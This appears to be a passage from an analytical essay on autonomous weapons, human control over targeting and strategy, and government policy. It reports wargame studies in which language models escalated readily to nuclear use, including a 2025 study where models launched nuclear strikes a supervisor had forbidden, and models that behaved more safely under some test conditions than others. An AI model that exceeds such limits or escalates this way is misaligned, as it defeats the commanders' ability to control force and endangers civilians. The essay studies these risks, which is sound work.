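An officer's veto and a tighter order can be compared by how many wrongful attacks each prevents. The baseline is the original twelve-hour order, which is expected to cause 0.5 wrongful attacks.

| Arrangement | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| Twelve hours, no supervisor | 0.5 |
| Twelve hours, officer who stops one wrongful attack in five | 0.4 |
| Twelve hours, officer who stops four in five | 0.1 |
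| Two hours, no supervisor | 0.08 |
| Twelve hours, roadblock that lets ten lorries a day through, no supervisor | 0.025 |
| The same roadblock, with the officer who stops four in five | 0.005 |

A good supervisor protects civilians almost as well as cutting the twelve-hour order to two hours would, and still keeps the bridge closed for all twelve. A poor supervisor protects them less than cutting the order to nine hours would. The army might not know which kind it has, because both would have the same screen and the same switch.

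Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to test whether screeners notice them. An army could similarly test its officers during exercises by inserting pictures of lorries wrongly marked as tanks, which would also give them practice at refusing. If a system correctly marks ten tanks per watch and wrongly marks a lorry once every two watches on average, about 95 per cent of its marks are correct, so an officer could approve dozens in a row before one deserved a veto. If engineers made the classifier ten times more accurate on lorries, the officer would see a mistake about once in twenty watches and might be even less ready for it.

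The officer is most likely to stop four in five if they have information from outside the system, such as from a daylight camera or a soldier at the roadblock, and enough time to use it. It would help if the system held fire unless the officer approved, because when several vehicles arrived together and the officer ran out of time, the lorries would be spared. Some tanks would also get across. A commander might accept that at a bridge, but a ship's captain could not accept letting an incoming missile through.

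An earlier decision usually adds more control than a supervisor who has only seconds to act or sees only the machine's conclusion. Whoever set the Patriot's criteria could have consulted intelligence on Iraq's missiles without time pressure, and tighter criteria would probably have protected the Tornado without requiring a frightened crew to doubt their screen. Tighter criteria might also miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had, but a commander can weigh that risk in advance, with better information than the crew had in their one minute.

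An early decision can also become outdated, as it did at Minab, where somebody had classified the site years before it became a target. A person who checked a recent satellite image just before the strike could have helped more than any limit based on the old record. Commanders could require this check before any strike on a fixed site, though under such a rule they would probably have hit fewer targets on the first day. CNN's sources describe a weaker safeguard, a warning that a senior officer could override, and say that officers in a hurry overrode it.

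## How far apart are tactical and strategic autonomy?

An officer who approves a strike judges one building or one vehicle. Governments and senior commanders hold strategic direction, the authority to decide what an operation is for, where it may spread and when it ends. Even if every target were checked perfectly, they would still have to decide whether the strikes should go on.

Formally, tactical autonomy leaves strategic decisions to people. A machine that picks which tank to hit at a bridge does not decide whether the province is worth holding. But people can lose control of strategy without any machine gaining the power to change an objective, if the machines' tactical choices change the war before anyone with authority notices.

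### Prediction and judgement

Machines pursue objectives better than they choose them, and Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) explain much of the reason in *Prediction and Judgment*. In Georgia Tech's summary, their model divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgement about what to do given one's goals and values, and the action. Machine learning has made prediction much easier. This makes data and judgement more valuable, because a prediction is useless to someone who doesn't know what they want.

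Suppose the ferry that the enemy is loading downstream of the bridge belongs to a neutral neighbour. Software predicts that if the commander sinks it, there is a 95 per cent chance that the neighbour will only protest and a 5 per cent chance that it will join the war. Call the gain from sinking the ferry 1, and the cost of a wider war C. Sinking the ferry makes sense only if

1 > 0.05 × C

which means that C must be below 20. If the government thinks a wider war would be ten times as bad as leaving the ferry alone, the commander should sink it. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the commander should let the tanks across.

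Better data might change the 5 per cent figure to 2 or 8, but no sensor can measure C, because it depends on what the government cares about. Someone could enter a value, as people do for the sites that interceptors defend, but it could be out of date overnight if an ally drops out.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. They expect uncertainty, friction inside organisations and constant controversy. But armies can fail to provide the people they need. The Pentagon, for example, made cuts to civilian protection before the Minab strike.

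### Can a machine learn strategy?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that machine learning is inductive, because it finds patterns in many past cases and extends them to new ones. Command in war, they say, needs abduction, which means working out the best explanation for evidence that is incomplete, often deceptive and sometimes without precedent. They think more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction.

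The dogfighting agents could learn because they had billions of practice fights and a clear score. Nobody can fight billions of wars for practice, and the next enemy may behave differently from the last. Strategy also has no agreed score. When experts wrote questions about nuclear policy for a benchmark in 2026, they supplied no correct answers, partly because experts disagree starkly about what the answers are. Without correct answers, it is hard to train a model in good strategy or to tell whether it has learned any.

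Some recent evidence fits Hunter and Bowen's argument, including the models' weakness at inference in the staff-planning benchmark. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated crises between language models, which predicted each other fairly well until conditions changed. GPT-5.2 tended to show restraint, and its opponents came to predict this. When a deadline approached and GPT-5.2 was about to lose, it escalated sharply, and opponents that relied on its record lost.

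But the models may still have been able to produce a better explanation. In one of those games, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted another threat rather than a strike. It had produced the right explanation but given it too little weight. Human leaders have made the same mistake and, like the models, have no record of past nuclear wars to learn from.

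Hunter and Bowen apply their claim to both tactical and strategic command. It looks too strong for narrow tactical tasks, since learned agents now fly intercepts of real jets. For strategy, the evidence supports a weaker claim than "never". Current models can produce plans and reasons that look sensible, but nobody has a good way to check whether a strategy is sound before it is used in a war.

### Language models in simulated wars

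In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries, and most later experiments of this kind build on theirs. Eight nations, all played by the same model, acted over fourteen simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and added up the scores. They tested five models in three opening situations, ten times each.

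All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the fourteen days. In the neutral scenario, which began with no attacks, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, none of GPT-4's, and about 7 per cent of those of a version of GPT-4 without safety training.

All of these models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in twelve later models, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden. Better reasoning didn't reduce this behaviour. A model that launches a forbidden strike has exceeded the limits people set for it, which is closer to strategic autonomy than anything reported from a real weapon.

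In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model and found that its behaviour depended heavily on its instructions. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut it by 48 per cent. Adding a fifty-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

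Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result also suggests that whoever writes a model's instructions has a good deal of influence over strategy, perhaps without realising it, because a sentence or two can halve the model's escalation. The study also didn't measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their objectives. A government wants to keep its province as well as avoid war, and a low escalation score shows only that it might avoid war.

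### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's 2026 study used much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), though later versions have replaced them. Each played the leader of a nuclear power against the others and against a copy of itself, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

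In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for targets on or near the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far safer than it turned out to be.

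The rules partly explain this. The side that takes the more forceful action generally gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game, so a model that offered a concession would usually lose territory. Real leaders also lose something when they concede, but they may keep their cities, which matter more than the disputed territory.

The game also simulated accidents such as misunderstood orders. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with one that was one to three steps more extreme, never milder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Payne also reports this, but elsewhere he cites GPT-5.2 as willing to escalate to all-out nuclear war.

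The same post criticises news reports for making the models sound far more aggressive than they were, since even the most aggressive one used nuclear weapons in at most 11 per cent of its actions. This figure is compatible with the 95 per cent because the risk accumulates over many decisions. An average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one.

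### One question at a time

In the largest test so far, however, models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, in thousands of versions with different countries and wording. The models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers.

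Repeated decisions explain part of the gap with Payne's games. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, 31 decisions would give a 47 per cent chance of at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models, the scenarios and above all the task. Jensen's models recommended a single action and received no response from an opponent, whereas Payne's models had to win their games.

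The advice was also unstable, which is more worrying for anyone planning to use it. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others, although only chance and the order of the options had changed. Models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias because it may reflect real differences in doctrine.

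A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it was also the most likely both to avoid escalation altogether and to recommend nuclear use.

### What a simulated crisis can show

If a company claimed that its model never escalates under pressure, one simulation in which it did would disprove the claim. Researchers can also use simulations to find out what changes a model's behaviour, such as a deadline or an instruction to consider de-escalation, by rerunning the same crisis with one thing changed.

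Wargames between models can't show how likely a real war is. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that military wargames exist to study how people decide under pressure, so games between models yield data about models. They also suggest that models escalate so readily because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it, and the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but as they admit, nobody can trace a model's choice back to its training data.

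Few studies compare models with humans. Jensen and colleagues made no such comparison themselves, but they cite a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. No experiment described here tests the arrangement most likely to matter, in which a human leader receives a model's advice along with everyone else's.

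### Plans on the commander's screen

That arrangement already exists in some form. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that strategists already use models for advice, which shapes their discussions.

The influence is probably greatest at the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described an "interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders faster access to better information, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. He promised to keep human judgement at the centre of "every targeting decision".

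This promise covers the choice of targets, but not which battles to fight or in what order. Tools for battle management and decision support could affect both of those decisions. Wood and colleagues note that decision-support systems can generate, evaluate and rank whole courses of action, and that how the systems frame the options can distort a person's judgement.

Suppose a government wants to hold the province without letting the war spread across the border. Planning software compares four ways to secure the near bank.

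| Plan | Hours until the near bank is secure | Chance of fighting across the border |
|---|---|---|
| Strike fuel depots near the border | 8 | 20% |
| Ambush the column on the border road | 9 | 15% |
| Destroy a rail yard | 10 | 12% |
| Close the bridge | 12 | 3% |

The software ranks the plans by speed and shows the commander the three fastest. The commander is worried about the border and so chooses the rail yard. The commander has chosen freely and for a good reason, but has accepted four times the risk of a plan that never appeared on the screen. Whoever decided to rank the plans by speed had more influence over the war's limits than the commander did.

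Hepworth and colleagues fairly object that any information a person receives can influence a decision, not just information displayed by software. A human staff also drops options before the commander sees them, but the commander can ask a staff officer what they left out and why. And if many headquarters rely on the same software, they may all miss the same plan, whereas separate staffs would probably miss different ones.

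Some simple precautions can help. Before seeing any plans, the commander can decide how to rank them and require the list to include the one least likely to widen the war. If a language model wrote the plans, the staff can run it several times and show how much its advice varied. A few officers can also write their own plan before looking at the software's. None of these precautions works if the commander has only a minute to choose.

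The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke described a more extreme version in 2023. Advocates of human-machine teams often compare them to centaurs, with a human head directing a machine's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more teams to be minotaurs, with software as the head and people carrying out its instructions. A soldier who goes where the planning network directs and fires at the targets it marks is part of a minotaur. Under the functional definition, such a team isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person pulls the trigger. Yet that person may know less about the purpose of the attack than the crew of a Phalanx gun does.

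### When a tactical choice changes the war

Peacekeepers often travel in white armoured vehicles. Suppose one of these reaches the bridge at night. It has the right length, a hot engine and a turret, and a thermal camera can't show that it is white. The system correctly classifies it as an armoured vehicle and destroys it, but the government has killed peacekeepers from three countries it hoped would broker a truce.

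People can also make tactical decisions that risk escalating a conflict. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to attack a missile site if this happened. Kennedy had a few hours to think and decided to hold off. The crisis ended the next day.

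Autonomy removes the person who might hesitate before firing, and it can greatly increase the number of strikes. If one strike in a thousand causes a political disaster, ten strikes carry a 1 per cent chance of at least one disaster, and a thousand carry a 63 per cent chance. American forces made more than a thousand strikes on the first day in Iran. A careful commander would therefore want a lower risk per strike as the pace rises, but a faster pace also leaves less time to check each strike.

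Two automated forces could also escalate a conflict by responding to each other. Suppose each answers an attack with 10 per cent more force than it received. After 25 responses, the attacks are about eleven times as strong as the first. Governments have more than three weeks to stop the escalation if each response takes a day, but only about four minutes if each takes ten seconds.

If each reply were 10 per cent weaker than the attack before it, the same 25 exchanges would reduce the fighting to about 7 per cent of its original level. The danger comes from combining speed with a rule that escalates, and people write that rule. But even a rule to match each attack exactly would escalate the fighting if each side overestimated its own damage by a tenth.

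Something like this happened in a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, described in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Human players directed heavily automated forces in a crisis involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND also warned that machines may be bad at recognising signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A single role-playing game can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

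Paul Scharre compares the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Prices began to recover after a safeguard at one exchange halted trading in an important contract for five seconds, but armies at war have no similar institution that can pause both sides.

A runaway exchange is still a forecast. Both sides would need orchestration software with authority to strike back, and there is no public evidence that anyone has granted it. Phalanx can't order a counterattack, and a drone without an antenna can't coordinate a reply with headquarters.

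Drift can also happen more slowly and with less advanced technology. Suppose the system at the bridge may return fire at any gun that shells it. On the first day it destroys a mortar three kilometres away. The enemy pulls its guns back, and the system sends drones after them, to eight kilometres on the second day and fifteen on the third. Every strike obeys the rule and none crosses the border, but the government, which wanted to close a bridge for half a day, is now fighting an artillery campaign across half the province.

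Human armies also drift into wider wars, but they usually have to ask for reinforcements, which alerts the capital that something has changed. A force of cheap drones may not need reinforcements, and its daily reports would list more and more guns destroyed, which looks like success. Limits on each strike don't prevent this, because every strike is within them. The commander needs an overall limit, such as a maximum depth or number of strikes, after which the system may only defend the bridge until somebody decides whether to continue.

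### Closer control from the capital

Better communications could have the opposite effect. In 1962 messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. In 2011 President Obama and his advisers sat in the White House and followed the raid that killed Osama bin Laden as it happened. A leader today can learn about a tactical decision in seconds and sometimes reverse it, which no government could do for most of history.

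Machines may even be easier to restrain than soldiers. When a government agrees to a ceasefire, the news can take hours to reach every unit, and some soldiers ignore the ceasefire. Software can send a new prohibition to thousands of connected weapons at once, and they won't keep fighting out of anger. It can also record every strike. Someone worried about losing strategic direction might therefore prefer a well-connected machine to a platoon that can't be reached.

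However, the argument depends on a connection that an enemy can jam, and on the leader's attention. The bin Laden raid was a single operation that planners had prepared for months. A thousand strikes in a day come to one every 86 seconds. No leader could follow them all, so staff or software would have to choose which ones to show, and the leader would again be relying on what somebody else considered important.

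### A test for strategic direction

People have kept strategic direction of an operation if they can narrow, pause or end it in time and know enough about it to tell when they should.

To intervene in time, someone with authority has to learn of the problem, decide what to do, and get an order to the weapons. The order then has to take effect before the machines can do something irreversible. A ceasefire at the bridge is a simple example.

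| Arrangement | Longest it could go on attacking after a ceasefire | What the commander learns during the watch |
|---|---|---|
| One twelve-hour order, no link | Twelve hours | Nothing |
| Six two-hour orders, no link | Two hours | What somebody sees when checking the road between orders |
| One twelve-hour order, working link | However long the halt order takes to arrive | What the system reports |
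| The same link, and an observer at the roadblock | However long the halt order takes to arrive | What the observer sees as well |

If the enemy jams the link, the last two arrangements become as hard to stop as the first, unless the system stops attacking when it loses contact. A system given short orders takes longer to stop than one with a working link, but stopping it doesn't depend on a link. No arrangement that waits for a government would be fast enough to stop the exchange of fire that grows elevenfold in four minutes. The forces would have to pause by themselves, perhaps after three exchanges, when the attacks are only a third stronger than at the start. They could keep shooting down incoming missiles while people decided whether to strike back.

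Narrowing an operation can be harder than ending it. A commander who hears about the peacekeepers might order the system to spare white vehicles. A system with only a thermal camera can't follow that order, however good the link is, because it can't tell which vehicles are white. The commander would have to switch it off or close the road, and would lose some of the protection the bridge was supposed to give.

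The stop switch is also useless to someone who doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. The system would report the peacekeepers' vehicle as an armoured vehicle destroyed, and a summary for the capital would include it in the day's total. Only information from outside the system, such as a call from the observer or a complaint from the peacekeepers' government, would reveal what had happened. Similarly, a commander using planning software can't ask for the plan to close the bridge without knowing that it exists.

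An army could use an exercise to test whether commanders can stop the weapons and whether they find out when they need to. In one run, a senior commander would order a halt without warning and count the simulated strikes that followed. In another, the organisers would put a white vehicle among the tanks and time how long news of it took to reach someone with the authority to end the operation. If the news never arrived, that person wouldn't know to order a halt, however quickly the weapons could stop.

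## Where do governments draw the line?

American rules already require part of such an exercise. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, the armed services must test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. People must also be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend. These tests mostly concern the weapon and its operators, so a weapon could pass them even if news of a mistake never reached anyone who could end the operation.

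Rules on autonomous weapons can reserve four decisions for people: the objective, the limits on the weapon's use, the individual target and the strike. Governments mostly assume that people will set the objective, and they argue about the other three.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't say what level is appropriate. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

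The Congressional Research Service also explains that the phrase requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but doesn't require manual control. That list doesn't include which target to attack. The commander who gives the twelve-hour bridge order has decided all four, so the order could satisfy the requirement even though the machine picks every vehicle and fires without human approval.

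Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version of the directive, compares it with the revision in *NOTEWORTHY*. The original required only a time limit on engagements, and the revision adds a geographic one, so he concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. But the directive sets no maximum for either limit. A weapon must finish within the time and area its commander intended, and a commander who wants enemy armour kept out of a whole province for thirty days has specified both. The directive therefore requires people to set the limits but leaves their size to the commander's care and the law of war.

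The revision also softened the testing standard. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, but now it must provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a classifier will behave on an unfamiliar road, but somebody has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

### Who approves the weapon

Under a U.S. Department of Defense directive, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. A weapon must go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings take it outside its original approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress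 now requires notice of any waiver.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from special approval. The main exemption covers supervised systems that protect bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. Phalanx clearly qualifies. In 2023 the Pentagon widened the exemption to include weapons that are not beside the base they defend. Scharre points out that under the old rule, people nearby could have shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. Supervised weapons may now also defend uncrewed vehicles without special approval.

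The original bridge system has no supervisor, so it would need both reviews. A machine that hunted individual soldiers would need both too, but the directive wouldn't prohibit it. In either case, the senior officials approve a type of weapon for certain missions, targets and surroundings, and don't see the individual orders that commanders give.

The public can't see how strict these reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* interprets the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy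 doesn't prohibit them. Both can be true because the directive allows such a weapon if it passes review, and the public doesn't know whether one has. Congress requires an annual report on approvals and deployments through 2029.

The Pentagon doesn't always seem to follow its broader guidance on AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four of the ten officials reported requirements that didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps to teach these principles had filled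 three of the ten posts it was allowed. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo without the force of a directive. Still, a requirement for human judgement depends on staff like these to build it into screens, tests and training.

### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year afterwards. As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published an update, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one. It may have issued a new version privately. By law it must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the committees don't have to tell anyone else.

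The memorandum says little about who should pick targets. It asks for AI that respects the chain of command and is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to take corrective action as needed. A commander might meet that definition by learning in the morning that the bridge system had destroyed a flour lorry and having engineers fix the classifier by noon, though this would be too late to help the driver.

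Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. In a letter about the rewrite, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent adversaries from manipulating its weapons into friendly fire or attacks on civilians. The directive already requires testing against enemy countermeasures, so he is asking whether that requirement would survive pressure to adopt the weapons quickly.

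In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedure by which American forces decide what to strike. The document is unclassified but not public. According to a Bloomberg account carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

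That would mean the decision to strike is no longer reserved for people, though they could still veto it. The doctrine keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, and warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It also says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines for decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them. The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon, but it matters because officers learn from doctrine what to prepare for.

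The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its "AI technologies" don't autonomously select or strike targets. This goes further than the directive, but it describes current practice, which the Pentagon can change, and it doesn't define "critical". Phalanx has selected its own targets in automatic mode for decades, so the reply can be accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes such older automation.

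### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would join eleven existing combatant commands, the newest from 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version. She writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation in law. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the president can create the command under existing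 law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but may need Congress for the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

The memo's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems and integrate them across the services. It doesn't cover who will choose targets. The command could still influence that choice, because whoever buys thousands of weapons also decides whether they come with a radio link, a night camera or a stop switch. An officer at the bridge can use only the features the weapon has.

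### What counts as the weapon?

The rewrite of the directive has also reopened the question of what it should cover. CSIS wants the Pentagon to update its definition of an autonomous weapon system. It argues that people still apply the term to the drone, even though the software directing many drones may be what selects and engages targets. The definition CSIS proposes would cover any agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it is inside a munition or is software commanding one.

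At the bridge, this would put the classifier in the truck under the same testing and approval rules as the launcher ten kilometres behind it. The change is sensible, since a review of the launcher alone would show only that it fires on command. But CSIS says the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much broader than CSIS's own definition. Software that ranks intelligence reports or routes fuel can lead to a kill. If every such program needed approval from three senior officials twice, they would either block most of the Pentagon's software or approve applications without reading them. CSIS wants the Pentagon to experiment with autonomy sooner, not to slow down, and to do so under rules that cover the software that makes a weapon autonomous.

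Just Security recommends keeping the existing categories and clarifying them. Its main example concerns the "specific target group", the set of targets an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. In it, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

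The answer matters in practice because it determines who chose the target. If the swarm can follow each tank continuously from the moment the operator selects the formation, the operator's choice still applies. If it arrives later and looks for anything resembling a tank, it is attacking a class of object, and some of the tanks it finds may never have been in the formation. The Pentagon could settle this by ending a weapon's authority to attack when it loses track of the selected group.

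Just Security also points out that the same machine can fall into different categories depending on how an army uses it. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still had to approve each engagement. The company could presumably remove the approval step by changing the software.

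Both proposals find that the directive deals poorly with AI that plans operations, though they offer different remedies. Neither would fully solve the problem of the plan that never reached the commander's screen. The planning software in that case selects a course of action but does not engage targets, so even CSIS's formal definition excludes it.

### When a supplier sets the limit

Anthropic supplies AI models to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon has used them in operations against Iran. In early 2026 the company tried to reserve the final decision to use force for people, which the directive doesn't do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people should make that decision and that the technology wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

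The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions, and a legal battle followed. NSPM-11 then required agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Waivers can last up to a year.

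The government has a good argument that it, not the supplier, should decide. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and no army wants a supplier to withdraw a system in the middle of a battle. The weakness in its position is that a supplier that accepts any "lawful" use also accepts whatever the next version of Directive 3000.09 allows, because the directive is internal policy and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Beyond such policy, the main limit is the law of war, which on Sari's reading doesn't always require a person to verify the target.

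The supplier knows better than its customer how the model fails, which is a reason to listen to it about reliability. But a limit in one company's contract no longer applies if the Pentagon buys from a competitor. The limit also covers only that company's models, and many weapons that pick their own targets, including Harpy, don't use a language model.

### London, Beijing, Moscow and Kyiv

British policy has changed considerably since the government promised that weapons would always be under human control. Its 2017 doctrine defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher-level intent and direction", a standard that no existing machine clearly meets. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that other governments defined the term differently. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a defence ministry policy paper from 2022, instead calls for context-appropriate human involvement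 in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could mean real-time supervision, or control through operating limits that people set beforehand. In some contexts, therefore, British policy reserves only the setting of those limits for people. The bridge commander could argue that setting the boundary and the twelve hours was the human involvement the policy calls for.

China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and can teach itself to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, the ban would cover almost nothing that an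 army would want to buy, since few commanders would order a weapon they could never stop. The paper treats a highly autonomous weapon as acceptable if it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time, so it most clearly reserves for people the decision to stop the weapon.

Russia has argued in Geneva that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. This position does not reserve any particular decision for humans. Russian papers have also described lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed equipment other than munitions. Taken literally, that description would exclude the V2U and the AI-equipped Molniya, no matter which decisions are left to their software, because both explode on their targets.

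Ukraine's practice is better documented than its policy. Operators normally choose the target, but Ukrainian forces have been testing drones that select targets without an operator. Ukraine has endorsed an American-led political declaration on military AI, under which states should ensure senior oversight of high-consequence uses, train personnel against automation bias, and be able to disengage systems that behave in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't require a person to choose the target.

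### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Diplomats do the detailed work in a Group of Governmental Experts, where they revise a shared draft called the rolling text. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement.

That process did not keep "meaningful human control" as its central phrase. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the draft of November 2024 would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The new phrase combines the campaigners' word, "control", with the Americans' word, "judgement", and "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control depend on the circumstances.

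Requiring "context-appropriate" control avoids the problem that Amoroso and Tamburrini see in any single standard. But their if-then rules set the level of control for each use, while "context-appropriate" lets each government choose it. A government could decide that a twelve-hour order is appropriate in a market town at noon.

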